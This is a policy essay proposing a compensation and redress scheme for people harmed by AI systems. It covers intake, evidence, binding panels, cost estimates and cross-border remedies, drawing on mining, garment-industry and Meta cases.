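| Hospital, the deployer | Switch off either product | Correct the records and treat the patient | Pay for its own negligence | Check results after each update |
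| Patient, the affected stranger | Complain to the hospital | Ask for a corrected record | Sue | Report what happened |

Nobody can restore the patient's foot, so redress can only be partial. She can start each process but depends on others to finish it.

Competition among suppliers also affects what redress is possible. If one company supplies the whole system, it can find and fix the error more easily, but it has little reason to admit fault. The hospital may also be unable to drop only the faulty part. If the hospital buys from competing companies, it can replace the sepsis model, but the new one may read the same wrong notes. Hopkins and colleagues expect refunds and discounts to be more likely in a competitive market, but these would go to the hospital, not the patient.

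Under the new EU rules, the patient could sue the maker of any defective product that contributed to her injury. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the court can make any one of them pay the full amount, and that company can then try to recover part of the money from the others. The rules would not normally cover the hospital unless it had sold the product under its own name or substantially modified it. Otherwise, she would have to sue the hospital under national negligence law.

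The hospital should still be the first to answer her complaint. She knows where to find it, it has her records, and it can stop using the products immediately. But it would be unfair to make the hospital pay the full cost of a supplier's mistake. Hopkins and colleagues warn that large model providers can impose contracts that disclaim responsibility, and a small clinic would struggle to negotiate better terms.

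The Directive's treatment of distributors suggests a fairer arrangement. If an injured person can't identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable. A similar duty for deployers would require the hospital either to tell the patient which AI products it had used and who supplied them, or to pay for the harm.

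## A redress scheme that developers and deployers could run

A workable scheme would let anyone harmed by an AI system complain to whichever company they can find, and an outside panel could order that company to put things right. For a chatbot with 20 million users, this might cost about $12 million a year, or 60 cents per user. This is a rough estimate based on assumed figures, because the large AI companies haven't published how many people complain about harmful output. Most parts of the scheme have worked somewhere, but nobody has tried them all together.

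### Taking the complaint and saving the evidence

Anyone should be able to complain, online or by phone, with or without an account. Most large developers already let people without an account use their privacy forms. At Porgera, where the scheme relied on word of mouth and a single office, some women heard of it too late to claim.

The form can also put people off. Wisniak (2025) notes in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* that reporting systems typically make users choose from fixed categories. Wisniak suggests that a language model could instead ask them to explain the problem in their own words, but adds that this might frustrate some users. Someone who blames a chatbot for a death should be able to talk to a person straight away.

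The main drawback of open access is that some people will use it to hide the truth. A politician could ask a company to stop its chatbot from mentioning a real conviction. Staff should check that a statement is false before they block it permanently, and the company should publish how many requests to block statements it refuses.

Staff would sort complaints by severity and work to these limits:

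- **Sexual images:** removal within 48 hours.
- **False statements:** correction within 14 days.
- **Financial losses:** payment within 30 days of receiving proof of the loss.
- **Serious injury or death:** a decision and payment within six months, with counselling or other urgent care in the first week.

The time limit for removing images matches the one in the US Take It Down Act. X has shown that this is feasible by removing images reported as copyright violations within 25 hours.

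Deadlines can backfire, as they did at the Latin American mine where staff hurried to close cases before anyone had carried out the remedy. A company should therefore count a deadline as met only when the claimant has the correction or the money. It can hide an image before examining the complaint, but the person who posted the image should be able to appeal.

The company should also preserve the relevant logs within hours of receiving a complaint, before it decides whether the complaint is eligible. Appeals Centre Europe had to decide most of its cases by default because platforms hadn't supplied the content.

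Privacy is the best argument against keeping logs. They contain things that people told a chatbot in confidence, and the complainant may not have taken part in the conversation. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) reports that it planned to sell its app and data, including private conversations, to a newly formed company for $32 million. State attorneys general had already told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address privacy and child safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

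A hold should therefore cover only conversations that match the complaint, for example by date and name. Only the people handling the case should be able to open the copy, and the company should delete it once the claim is over and the deadline for suing has passed. Neither the company nor a buyer should sell it or train models on it. If the log no longer exists, the panel should accept a plausible account unless other evidence contradicts it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights similarly wants states to shift the burden of proof for AI-related harm to companies and public authorities.

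### A first answer and a chance to settle

The company that receives a complaint should answer it within five working days, even if another company made the mistake. In its answer, the company should name the AI systems involved and their suppliers, and tell the claimant what will happen next. Moffatt's case against Air Canada was simple partly because he could hold the airline responsible for its own chatbot.

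A company that can't fix the problem may just forward the complaint, as the RSC does with complaints about wages. The first company should therefore remain responsible for the complaint until another company accepts it in writing.

Staff should then try to settle the case. At the dispute body User Rights, more than a third of completed cases ended in early settlement, and an AI company could correct many false statements the same way.

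Early settlement is riskier when money is involved. The women at Porgera accepted offers that were probably far below what a good lawyer could have won. So no offer should be lower than the published award for that kind of harm, and claimants should have 30 days to consider it and free access to an independent adviser. The company should also publish how many cases it settles over each product, so that it can't spend years quietly settling claims over the same mistake.

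### A panel whose rulings bind the company

If the two sides can't agree, a panel from outside the company should decide. Companies could choose one member, organisations representing claimants could choose another, and those two could choose the chair. The outside panel at Williamson was much more willing to uphold claims than the company was at North Mara.

The rulings have to be binding because some companies ignore recommendations, as Meta usually does with those from User Rights. Yet Meta has accepted binding Oversight Board rulings on individual posts. An AI company could sign a contract that lets claimants enforce the panel's decisions in court. The Bangladesh Accord was also a binding contract, but workers had to rely on their unions to start an arbitration.

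A company could reasonably fear that a panel it doesn't control will make an expensive mistake. Each side should therefore be able to appeal once, to different panel members, and a published schedule should cap awards. Claimants need the right to appeal at least as much as companies do, since most appeals at Porgera succeeded.

### The awards and the money to pay them

Each award would combine the loss the claimant can document with a fixed sum based on how serious the harm was. For example, a person who lost a job because of a false accusation might get six weeks' pay plus $1,000. Rana Plaza's formula shows that a schedule can work for thousands of people without lengthy arguments. Lost pay will vary between countries, but the fixed sum shouldn't, because a false accusation of rape is no less distressing in a poor country.

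AI harms vary more than injuries from a collapsed building do. A false accusation, for example, may reach two people or two million. So in exceptional cases the panel should be able to award up to twice the scheduled sum, with written reasons. Any limit is hardest on people with the worst injuries, which was the problem with the cap at Rana Plaza, but under this scheme they could still sue for more.

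The company should put a year's expected costs into a trust before it accepts the first complaint. Petra's financial trouble showed why, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that AI companies face the same risk. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reports that on 11 October, the day before the bankruptcy filing, a referee approved individual settlements with the families who had already sued. The terms are secret. Anyone who brings a new claim over past harm will probably have to compete with Character.AI's other creditors.

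A trust takes money away from other uses, including safety work, and a struggling company may not have the money to fund one. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Character.AI's chief executive blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A new company could build the trust gradually, at five cents per user each month in the example below. But a company that can't afford this leaves the people it may injure to bear the risk of its failure.

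Claimants should not have to sign a general waiver of legal claims, and those at Rana Plaza did not. If a court later awards more, the company can deduct what it has already paid. Some companies will offer less without a waiver, but they could still negotiate a final settlement with a claimant who has an independent lawyer, as long as the claimant gets the scheduled award whether or not they settle.

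### Outside monitors and the new AI assessors

An independent monitor should inspect a random sample of files, phone claimants to check that they received what the company promised, and publish the number of people at each stage. Awards at Williamson rose after the monitors criticised them. But Petra appointed those monitors, and another company could choose a lenient one, so a body shared by many companies should appoint the monitor.

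The outside assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in late 2026 do a different job. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI chose METR and three other organisations to examine its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring systems (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of the three, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

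Neither programme appears to give the assessors a role in individual complaints, and their access may also be limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme gives far less than the "employee level" access the company's chief executive promised.

Assessors could still help with redress by testing whether a repair has worked, because they know how to test models and already work inside the companies. Checking whether a bereaved family has received its payment is a job for an auditor who can read the case files and call the family.

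### Repairing the product

After a complaint is upheld, engineers should look for the cause, fix it and test the result. Xiao and colleagues warn that companies sometimes remove one source of harm but leave the underlying design flaw, so similar harms may recur. Google's false claim about Wolf River Electric, for example, recurred.

Fixing a wrong answer can damage accurate ones. Engineers could use a narrow filter for the first few days while they work on a better correction, and test ordinary questions as well as the one the model got wrong. They should also add each upheld complaint to the tests that every new model must pass. If they can't find the cause, the company should tell the claimant so and keep the filter.

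### What the scheme would cost

Suppose a chatbot has 20 million monthly users, roughly the number that state attorneys general gave for Character.AI. Each year the company receives 10,000 complaints, or 500 per million users, which is half the rate at which Bangladeshi garment workers complain to the RSC. Assume 40% of these complaints are eligible. All the figures in the table are assumptions.

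| Harm | Eligible complaints | Days allowed | Staff hours each | Share upheld | Average award | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 80% | $2,000 | $1.6 million |
| False statements | 2,500 | 14 | 6 | 60% | $400 | $0.6 million |
| Financial loss | 400 | 30 | 10 | 50% | $1,000 | $0.2 million |
| Serious injury or death | 100 | 180 | 200 | 40% | $100,000 | $4.0 million |
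| Total | 4,000 | | | | | $6.4 million |

The eligible cases take 43,000 hours of work. Screening all 10,000 complaints for half an hour each takes another 5,000. At 1,600 hours a year per person, the company needs 30 staff, who cost $3.6 million at $120,000 each. Independent lawyers for the 100 injury claimants cost $1 million, at $10,000 per case. If 400 cases reach the panel at $2,000 each and the monitor costs $200,000, the panel and monitor add another $1 million.

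The total is $12 million, and just over half of it goes to 2,540 successful claimants. If staff use all the time allowed, about 180 cases will be open on an average day. A much larger number would be a sign to the monitor that the company was missing its deadlines.

Injury awards affect the yearly cost most. If the average award rises from $100,000 to $500,000, the yearly cost rises from $12 million to $28 million, or $1.40 per user, although only 40 claimants receive them. Doubling the number of complaints about false statements would add only about $1.8 million. A company that wants to save money will therefore press hardest for low injury awards, which is another reason not to let it write the schedule alone.

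Even $12 million would have been a lot for Character.AI, nearly a quarter of the $52 million it planned to raise by selling its app, data and other intellectual property. A company with few paying users might have to charge more, grow more slowly or leave out its riskiest features.

The estimate also assumes an ordinary year. If one in 100 of Grok's estimated 3 million sexualised images had led to a complaint, the resulting 30,000 cases would have kept all 30 staff busy for two and a half years. No complaints office can handle that, so the company should switch off the feature responsible when similar complaints suddenly rise.

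### One claim from complaint to payment

Suppose an employer offers Rosa, a driver, a job at $800 a week. The employer's recruitment firm uses an AI assistant to check her background, and the assistant falsely reports that she was convicted of theft. The employer withdraws the offer and tells her why. Rosa has never used the assistant and doesn't know who made it.

- **Day 1:** She phones the recruitment firm. It saves its log and tells the developer to do the same.
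- **Day 4:** The firm names the developer and confirms that it is handling her complaint. The log shows that the assistant confused her with someone who has the same name.
- **Day 9:** The developer blocks the false claim. The recruitment firm sends a correction to the employer, but the job has gone to someone else.
- **Day 45:** Rosa has started another job after six weeks without pay. She sends proof that she lost $4,800.
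- **Day 52:** The firm offers her $3,000. Her adviser points out that this is below the scheduled award, and she refuses.
- **Day 68:** The panel awards her $4,800 plus $1,000 for the false accusation.
- **Day 74:** The trust pays her $5,800, one day before the deadline.

The two companies then argue about who should bear the cost, but Rosa doesn't have to wait for the result. If the panel assigns 70% of the cost to the developer, the developer pays $4,060 and the recruitment firm pays $1,740. Rosa can still sue for defamation. If a court awards her $20,000, the companies owe her the remaining $14,200.

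The scheme would work less well for someone who never learns why the employer withdrew the offer, so the recruitment firm should have to tell applicants that it uses AI and show them what the assistant reported.

### Dividing the work between companies

Hopkins and colleagues point out that redress in an AI supply chain requires a remedy to be possible and the companies needed to provide it to agree or have no choice. For example, a hospital may want to correct a model it has no access to, while the developer who could correct it may have no contact with the patient. Contracts between them should settle in advance who does what.

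| Task | Developer | Deployer | Shared industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take complaints | Answer people harmed by its own products | Answer people affected by its use of AI | Run a common form and phone line |
| Keep evidence | Save model versions and safety flags | Save conversations, settings and decisions | Set rules on access and deletion |
| Stop the harm | Filter the output or withdraw the model | Switch off the feature and correct its records | Warn other companies with the same problem |
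| Pay | Contribute to the trust | Contribute to the trust | Pay claimants and divide the cost |
| Prevent a repeat | Repair and retest the model | Test it again in its own service | Publish patterns and appoint the panel and monitor |

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says that deployers can use their buying power to make AI suppliers provide a remedy or cooperate with one. A single clinic has little influence over a large developer, but a group of hospitals could refuse to buy from any developer that doesn't promise to do this.

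This division needs adjusting when a developer publishes its model for anyone to download. The developer can't log conversations on other people's computers or repair copies that people have already downloaded. The deployer then has to do both, and someone using the model privately may do neither.

A shared body would also be harder for one company to defund than Meta's Oversight Board. But competitors could use it to keep awards low, so claimants' representatives should hold at least half of its seats, and a regulator should approve the award schedule.

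### Courts, insurance, a public fund or an ombudsman

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a legal duty of care for chatbot companies instead of voluntary commitments. Florida's attorney general wants a law that would make companies pay heavy fines, compensate victims and accept outside supervision if their chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Courts can force a company to hand over evidence, and their rulings apply to companies that would never join a voluntary scheme.

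Moen found no ruling by late October 2026 that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, and most people with small losses can't sue. But a company is unlikely to accept a redress scheme's binding rulings unless it faces a serious risk of losing in court. The schemes at Montepuez and Williamson came about only because of lawsuits. Stronger liability and a redress scheme are therefore both needed.

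Governments could require AI companies to buy insurance, as they require drivers to, so that victims get paid even if the company has no money. Suppose a chatbot helped someone carry out an attack like the one at Tumbler Ridge, with 35 people killed or wounded. Awards of $100,000 each would use up $3.5 million of the example's $4 million annual budget for injuries. An insurer can spread that risk over many companies and charge careless ones more.

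However, insurers have little experience of AI injuries to base prices on. They may exclude the worst risks, and they save money when a claim fails. Insurance would work best to fund large awards, with the panel still deciding who gets them.

A no-fault fund would spare claimants from proving that a product was defective. The US programme for vaccine injuries works roughly this way. A tax on vaccines pays for it, and it presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time after vaccination. Legal settlements with large technology companies could also help pay for a fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) proposes spending such settlements on protecting the public, and states could reserve some of that money for compensation.

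Someone would still have to decide which injuries AI had caused. No list of symptoms separates a suicide that a chatbot encouraged from one that would have happened anyway. A no-fault fund is more promising for sexual images made with AI, because the harm is visible and the person who made the image may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

The fourth alternative is a public ombudsman who investigates complaints for free and can order companies to act. An ombudsman would be more independent than any body that companies fund. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) recommends judging responsible AI by whether people can get a remedy, and warns against governance that depends mainly on companies' own resources. According to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a few countries have begun setting up digital rights units within their human rights institutions.

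But an ombudsman needs staff and legal powers, and the National Contact Points often lack both. A government could also use the office to protect itself when its own AI system has harmed someone. If a country creates a strong, independent ombudsman, that office should replace the company scheme's panel. Companies would still have to save the logs, give the first answer and repair the product.

### Fraud, liability and private justice

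**Fraud.** AI makes it easy to fake a screenshot, and some of the claims at Williamson were false. Unlike a mine, an AI company can check many claims against its own logs. Larger awards should get more checking. In the example, an hour of staff time costs $75, so ten extra hours checking a $400 claim would cost more than paying it. Paying every small claim without question would attract more fraud, so staff could closely examine a random 5% of them and save full investigations for large awards.

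**Admission of liability.** Lawyers may advise a company not to pay or apologise because a claimant could use either against it in court. The scheme's rules can state that a payment is not an admission of liability, as Barrick's agreements did. British Columbia and many other places have laws that stop courts from treating an apology as proof of fault.

The investigation is a bigger concern for the company, because it may produce a document explaining exactly how the model failed. Claimants should be able to use the logs and test results in court, or the scheme would become a way to hide evidence. The panel's opinion about them need not bind a judge. Some companies will still decide that investigating is too risky, so a voluntary scheme won't be enough everywhere.

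Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good procedure can't replace public authority. A company that copies a court's procedures may make fairer decisions, but that doesn't explain why the company should make the rules. Abiri also describes research in China that found the outward forms of law made government power seem more legitimate, even when it was used for online censorship. Claimants' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a scheme is just.

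This objection is the hardest to answer. The scheme should adopt two of Abiri's own proposals, industry codes supervised by a regulator and an impartial review with published time limits. People should also still be able to go to court, where a judge can reject a rule that the companies have written in their own favour. Even with these safeguards, a private panel should decide only whether a particular person was harmed and what would put it right, not broad questions such as what a chatbot may say about politicians.

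**Small firms.** The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights holds that companies of any size must respect human rights but can join a grievance mechanism instead of running their own. Under the same assumptions, a firm with 20,000 users would receive ten complaints a year and face a successful injury claim about once in 25 years. It couldn't sensibly employ someone to remove images at night, and one $100,000 award could put it out of business. At 60 cents per user, it could pay the shared body $12,000 a year to handle complaints and cover the risk of an award.

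Flat fees would make careful firms pay for careless ones, so the fee should rise for companies with many upheld complaints. It should also depend on the kind of product, because a companion chatbot for teenagers will probably cause more serious harm than a tool that helps accountants format spreadsheets, even if both have 20,000 users.

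## Reaching people whose national courts are weak

In 2020, Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh asked Meta for $1 million to pay for schooling in their camps. They blamed Facebook for spreading the hatred that preceded their expulsion from Myanmar. More than six years later, they don't appear to have received any of it, and an American appeals court has rejected a related lawsuit. Kenyan courts have been more willing to hear claims against Meta, but cases that began there in 2022 are still unfinished. People in this position need a forum that doesn't depend on their own government or the company's goodwill, and practical help to use it.

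### What the Rohingya asked for

Military operations in Myanmar in 2017 drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from the west of the country, into Bangladesh. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) reports that the judges examined 43 Facebook pages that the military ran or was linked to. The judges treated the military's hate campaign as part of the evidence of genocidal intent, but found that the posts did not meet the legal test for direct incitement. The court hears only disputes between states, so it could not rule on the liability of Meta, Facebook's owner.

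The refugees first asked Meta directly. Seven youth groups wrote to its director of human rights in July 2020, and the community spent three months preparing a proposal for an education project. Meta refused in February 2021, saying it didn't directly engage in "philanthropic activities". Rohingya Khobor's *Rohingya demands for remediation from Meta* puts the request at 0.002% of Meta's 2021 profits.

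Meta's choice of words matters because philanthropy is optional, while the UN Guiding Principles ask a company that contributed to a harm to help put it right. Facebook had admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. When Amnesty International later called for reparations, Meta said it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's military to account, as Arab News reported, but that reply leaves out Meta's own role.

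In December 2021, 16 refugees complained to Ireland's National Contact Point under the OECD's guidelines. According to OECD Watch, they hoped mediation would be quicker than a lawsuit and would get them schools, which a court might be unable to order. The Irish office passed the complaint to its American counterpart in June 2022. The OECD's *An NGO & a social media company* lists the case as "in progress".

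In January 2025, a Rohingya activist, Maung Sawyeddollah, asked the US securities regulator to investigate whether Meta had misled shareholders about its role in the atrocities, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative (2025). An investigation could uncover useful evidence, but any penalty would be for deceiving investors and would not normally go to refugees.

### The American lawsuit

Rohingya refugees living in the United States also sued Meta in December 2021, seeking at least $150 billion. They argued that Facebook was a defective product because its algorithm promoted hateful posts, which drew more reactions than harmless ones. They added that people in Myanmar could post in Burmese but could report a post only in English.

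The trial court dismissed the refugees' suit against Meta because they had missed a two-year time limit. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* that recommending users' posts is a form of publishing, so Section 230 protected Meta.

The refugees had asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no such immunity. But their own expert could not find any Myanmar case about a social media company. The court concluded that Myanmar's interest in protecting its people was "insufficiently incorporated" into its law, so the weakness of the legal system the refugees had fled counted against them abroad.

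The refugees also lost what may have been their most promising argument, that the reporting tool was only in English. In 2025, the same appeals court had ruled that Section 230 did not bar a claim about a platform's poor reporting tools. But the refugees' lawyers mentioned the English-only tool just once in their opening brief, so the judges treated the argument as abandoned.

All three judges said their court's earlier decisions had read Section 230 too broadly. In May the refugees asked for a rehearing before a larger panel (MediaPost, *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*), which Meta opposed (Law360, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). The law professor Eric Goldman, who defends a broad Section 230, points out in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026) that the appeals court never said the trial court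 was wrong about the time limit, so the refugees could still lose on that ground even if they won on Section 230. Even a complete victory would bring no direct payment to anyone in the Bangladeshi camps, because the suit covers only refugees in the United States.

### Kenyan courts agree to hear cases against Meta

Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, was shot dead outside his home in November 2021, three weeks after a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to a rebel party. His son Abrham sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. The other plaintiffs were Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International adviser whom posts had falsely accused of being a rebel agent, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. The three allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during Ethiopia's civil war.

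Meta argued that Kenyan law didn't apply to it because it had not registered as a company there, and that the dispute arose from Facebook's terms of service, which send such claims to an American court. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reports that the High Court rejected both arguments. It held that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because Facebook posts were being reviewed at a centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed their case. The court was due on 12 November 2026, almost four years after the case began, to hear Meta's objections to new evidence. It had not yet decided whether Meta was at fault.

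The ruling is helpful but may be easy to avoid. Sama, the contractor that ran the Nairobi centre, stopped the work three months after the claimants filed. If jurisdiction depends on having a local centre, a company can reduce its legal exposure by moving the work elsewhere, and a chatbot developer may never have had staff in the country.

Kenya's Court of Appeal also decided in September 2024 that Meta could face trial over claims by content moderators who had worked for its contractors. The first moderator sued in 2022, and the dispute was still going on in November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). In one suit, 30 former moderators want 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*), or about $930,000 each. American moderators, by contrast, reached a $52 million settlement with Facebook in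 2020, less than two years after the first of them sued.

Other courts in the region have acted faster in simpler cases. In September 2026 a Lagos judge ordered Meta to pay $100,000 for profiling Nigerian users without a proper legal basis and gave it eight weeks to comply (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). So at least some courts in poorer countries can handle claims against technology companies. Government pressure may be a bigger problem. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

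### How many countries offer a route that works?

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of government action. Researchers in 135 countries answered up to 382 questions about laws, policies and government activity between November 2023 and September 2025, including questions about redress. They looked for public evidence of whether a rule existed, was binding and had been put into practice.

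The results suggest that working routes to redress are scarce. The average country scored about 35 out of 100. Only 28 countries had independent oversight bodies for AI, and fewer than one in five required the government to disclose its algorithmic systems. Where a country had a relevant policy, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases overall and in 45% of cases in developing countries. In developing countries, 22% of the policies were binding, compared with 58% in richer countries.

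These figures probably overstate how many people can get a remedy. The Index measures what governments do, so a country can get credit for a complaints office that has never remedied any harm. But people in a country without an AI oversight body may still be able to use an ordinary court or a data protection regulator.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Brazil's government automated decisions about who could get emergency aid. The Association for Progressive Communications (2025), a network of digital rights groups, says people who were wrongly refused could often challenge the decision only in court. Families who needed the money for food could hardly wait for a judgment.

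### Suing where the company is based

A lawsuit in the company's own country can put more pressure on it. *What Meta's US Settlement on Child Safety Means for Europe* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes Owen Bennett, a British technology policy expert, who thinks executives at an American company respond differently to American courts than to foreign regulators. British courts have allowed people harmed abroad to sue British parent companies, which is how the cases over the Williamson and Montepuez mines began.

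But the company can object to either court. Meta told the Kenyan judges that the Ethiopian claims belonged in the United States, where it has successfully used Section 230 against Rohingya claims. OpenAI has argued in California that the Tumbler Ridge cases belong in Canada. Each argument may be reasonable by itself, but a claimant can spend years, and most of a lawyer's budget, arguing over which court should hear the case. This is harder on refugees than on Canadian families with experienced lawyers.

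Three promises by AI companies would remove much of the difficulty:

- The company accepts claims either in its home courts or in the courts of any country where it offers the product, and the claimant chooses.
- It does not use its terms of service against people who never agreed to them, or to block claims for serious harm.
- The time limit for suing stops running while a complaint to the company is open.

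Claimants will pick whichever court awards the most money, as companies would object, but a judge can still refuse a case that has no real connection with the country. The promises also wouldn't make lawyers affordable, so most people with smaller losses need something cheaper than a court.

### Arbitration that affected people can start

Most countries have signed the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. A claimant could therefore win an award in one country and collect it from a company's assets in another.

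The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, which a group of lawyers and academics published in 2019, adapt ordinary commercial arbitration to claims by victims. An AI company could use them as follows:

1. It publishes a standing offer to arbitrate claims of serious harm, or signs a contract with organisations that represent affected people.
2. A claimant or one of those organisations accepts the offer by filing a claim. Many people with similar claims can file together.
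3. The arbitrators can order the company to produce documents, hear witnesses remotely and conceal the identity of anyone in danger.
4. They issue an award, which is normally public and which the claimant can take to a court for enforcement.

The first step is the weak point, because nobody can force a company to agree to arbitration. No victim seems to have won a public award under the Hague Rules yet. Enough public pressure might persuade an AI company to agree, as it persuaded brands to sign the Bangladesh Accord. The contract it signs should let affected people, or local organisations they choose, start a case themselves.

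Arbitration is also expensive, since the parties have to pay the arbitrators. A $300,000 case would be absurd for one $5,000 claim, but if 500 people complain about the same faulty credit-scoring model, the cost is $600 each. The company should pay these costs unless a claim is dishonest, and the outside panel described earlier should handle the rest. OpenAI's American consumer terms provide for individual arbitration, which is close to the opposite of this arrangement.

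### India's public appeal committees

A government can set up an appeal body without waiting for its courts to improve. Since March 2023, India has had three Grievance Appellate Committees for disputes with online platforms. A user first complains to the platform's grievance officer. A user who is dissatisfied with the answer has 30 days to appeal online, and the committee aims to decide within another 30. The platform must comply with the decision and publicly report that it has.

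On paper this is better than the EU's non-binding system, but few people use it. India has more than 800 million internet users, yet the committees probably received only a few thousand appeals in their first two years. Appeals Centre Europe alone received over 24,000 disputes in a year. The Indian government tends to report how many appeals the committees have closed, not how many users got their account back or had an abusive post removed. The committees also don't award compensation.

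Their independence is a more serious concern. The central government appoints all the members, and it also asks platforms to remove posts, including posts that criticize it. A journalist whose post disappeared after an official complained might reasonably doubt that such a committee would restore it. A better version would let courts or parliament appoint the members and publish every decision with names removed. It would also need to cover chatbots explicitly, because the current rules are about platforms that carry other people's content.

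### What claimants need close to home

A good forum abroad is little use to people who can't reach it. In 2025 the Association for Progressive Communications told the UN that company grievance procedures for AI were inadequate, but it also described some promising practices, such as offline reporting and support in several languages. It named no company and gave no figures on remedies, so mining and garment factories offer better evidence of what works.

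A company should pay trusted local organisations to take complaints, and claimants should be able to choose among them. Workers at Dindigul reported problems to trained colleagues far more often than Bangladeshi workers phoned a hotline. The company should give these organisations a fixed budget, because paying them for each successful claim would encourage false claims.

People should be able to complain in any language they can use the product in, such as Burmese. Someone who speaks the language should read serious complaints, since a machine translation may miss a threat or a slur. For languages without a standard written form, staff should accept voice recordings.

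**Offline access.** Bangladesh restricted mobile internet in the Rohingya camps for about a year from September 2019, so refugees there could not have relied on a web form to file complaints. Phone lines and regular visits cost more but also reach people who can't read.

Visits are safer for claimants when the partner also helps with school forms or medical appointments, because they then have an ordinary reason to go. The office at Porgera gave them no such reason. If the claim involves officials or soldiers, the company should store names outside the country and give them to the government only if a court compels it to.

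**Legal help.** Each claimant with a serious injury should have a free lawyer. Unlike the lawyers at Williamson, this lawyer should see the file several days before any offer and be able to speak to the client alone. A local lawyer could work with one in the company's home country who knows what the claim might be worth there.

Refugees often can't open a bank account, so they could choose to be paid by mobile money, in cash through a partner organization, or in stages. A monitor should contact them privately afterwards to check that they still have the money. At Porgera, relatives took money from the women who received it, and a transfer record would not have shown this.

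These additions needn't be very expensive. Suppose a company receives 1,000 complaints a year from a poor country and pays ten local workers $12,000 each to take them. Translation and travel cost $80 per complaint. The total is $200,000, which adds $200 to the $1,200 that each complaint would cost under the example scheme for a chatbot with 20 million users. The first year would probably cost more, because partners would have to explain the scheme to people who had never heard of it.

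### Should awards follow local incomes?

Almost everyone accepts that compensation for lost pay should depend on what the person earned, but people disagree about compensation for pain, fear or humiliation. At Porgera, Enodo thought these payments should depend on average income, and EarthRights disagreed.

Suppose a chatbot company pays $10,000 for the distress caused by a serious false accusation in a country where the average income is $60,000. If the company scaled awards by income, it would pay $333 for the same distress in a country where the average income is $2,000.

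The best argument for the lower figure is that the company may not be able to afford the higher one. If it has a million users in the poorer country, earns $1 a year from each and loses 50 such claims a year, awards of $10,000 would cost it $500,000, half its revenue there. Awards of $333 would cost about $17,000. Facing the higher bill, the company might withdraw a product that many people find useful, or not offer the scheme in that country.

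Suppose the company could prevent all 50 accusations by spending $100,000 on better testing in the local language. If awards are $333, the testing takes six years to pay for itself, and a manager might decide to keep paying victims instead. If awards are $10,000, the testing pays for itself in about ten weeks, and the company avoids paying $500,000 in awards.

The second calculation is more convincing, at least for harms that a company can prevent. Awards that follow local incomes make it cheapest to neglect the people who have the least protection, and many AI models already work worse in their languages. The fixed part of an award should therefore be the same everywhere. If a company could show that this would force it to leave, adjusting for local prices would be a fairer compromise than adjusting for income. For example, if goods cost 40% as much in the poorer country, the award would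 be $4,000.

Paying less would also somewhat reduce fraud and the danger to claimants, but careful checks and a choice of payment method would deal with those risks more directly.

### Does a private scheme let governments off?

The main objection to a company scheme is that it may relieve governments of the pressure to build courts. Judges may have fewer cases to learn from, and voters who can take complaints to a company may stop demanding better judges. A government that wants investment could point to the scheme as proof that people already have a remedy. This worry is more than theoretical in Kenya, which has an interest in outsourcing jobs. In a foreword to the Index, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation warns of a similar problem with government commitments on AI, where "recognition begins to stand in for remedy".

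Bangladesh provides some evidence both for and against the worry that private redress holds back state systems. Garment workers used the Accord far more than the labour inspectorate, so the Accord may have taken work that the state should have learned to do. But without it, many of those workers would probably not have complained at all. The Rana Plaza compensation scheme didn't prevent Bangladesh from starting its injury insurance pilot, and may have helped by showing that no-fault payments were possible.

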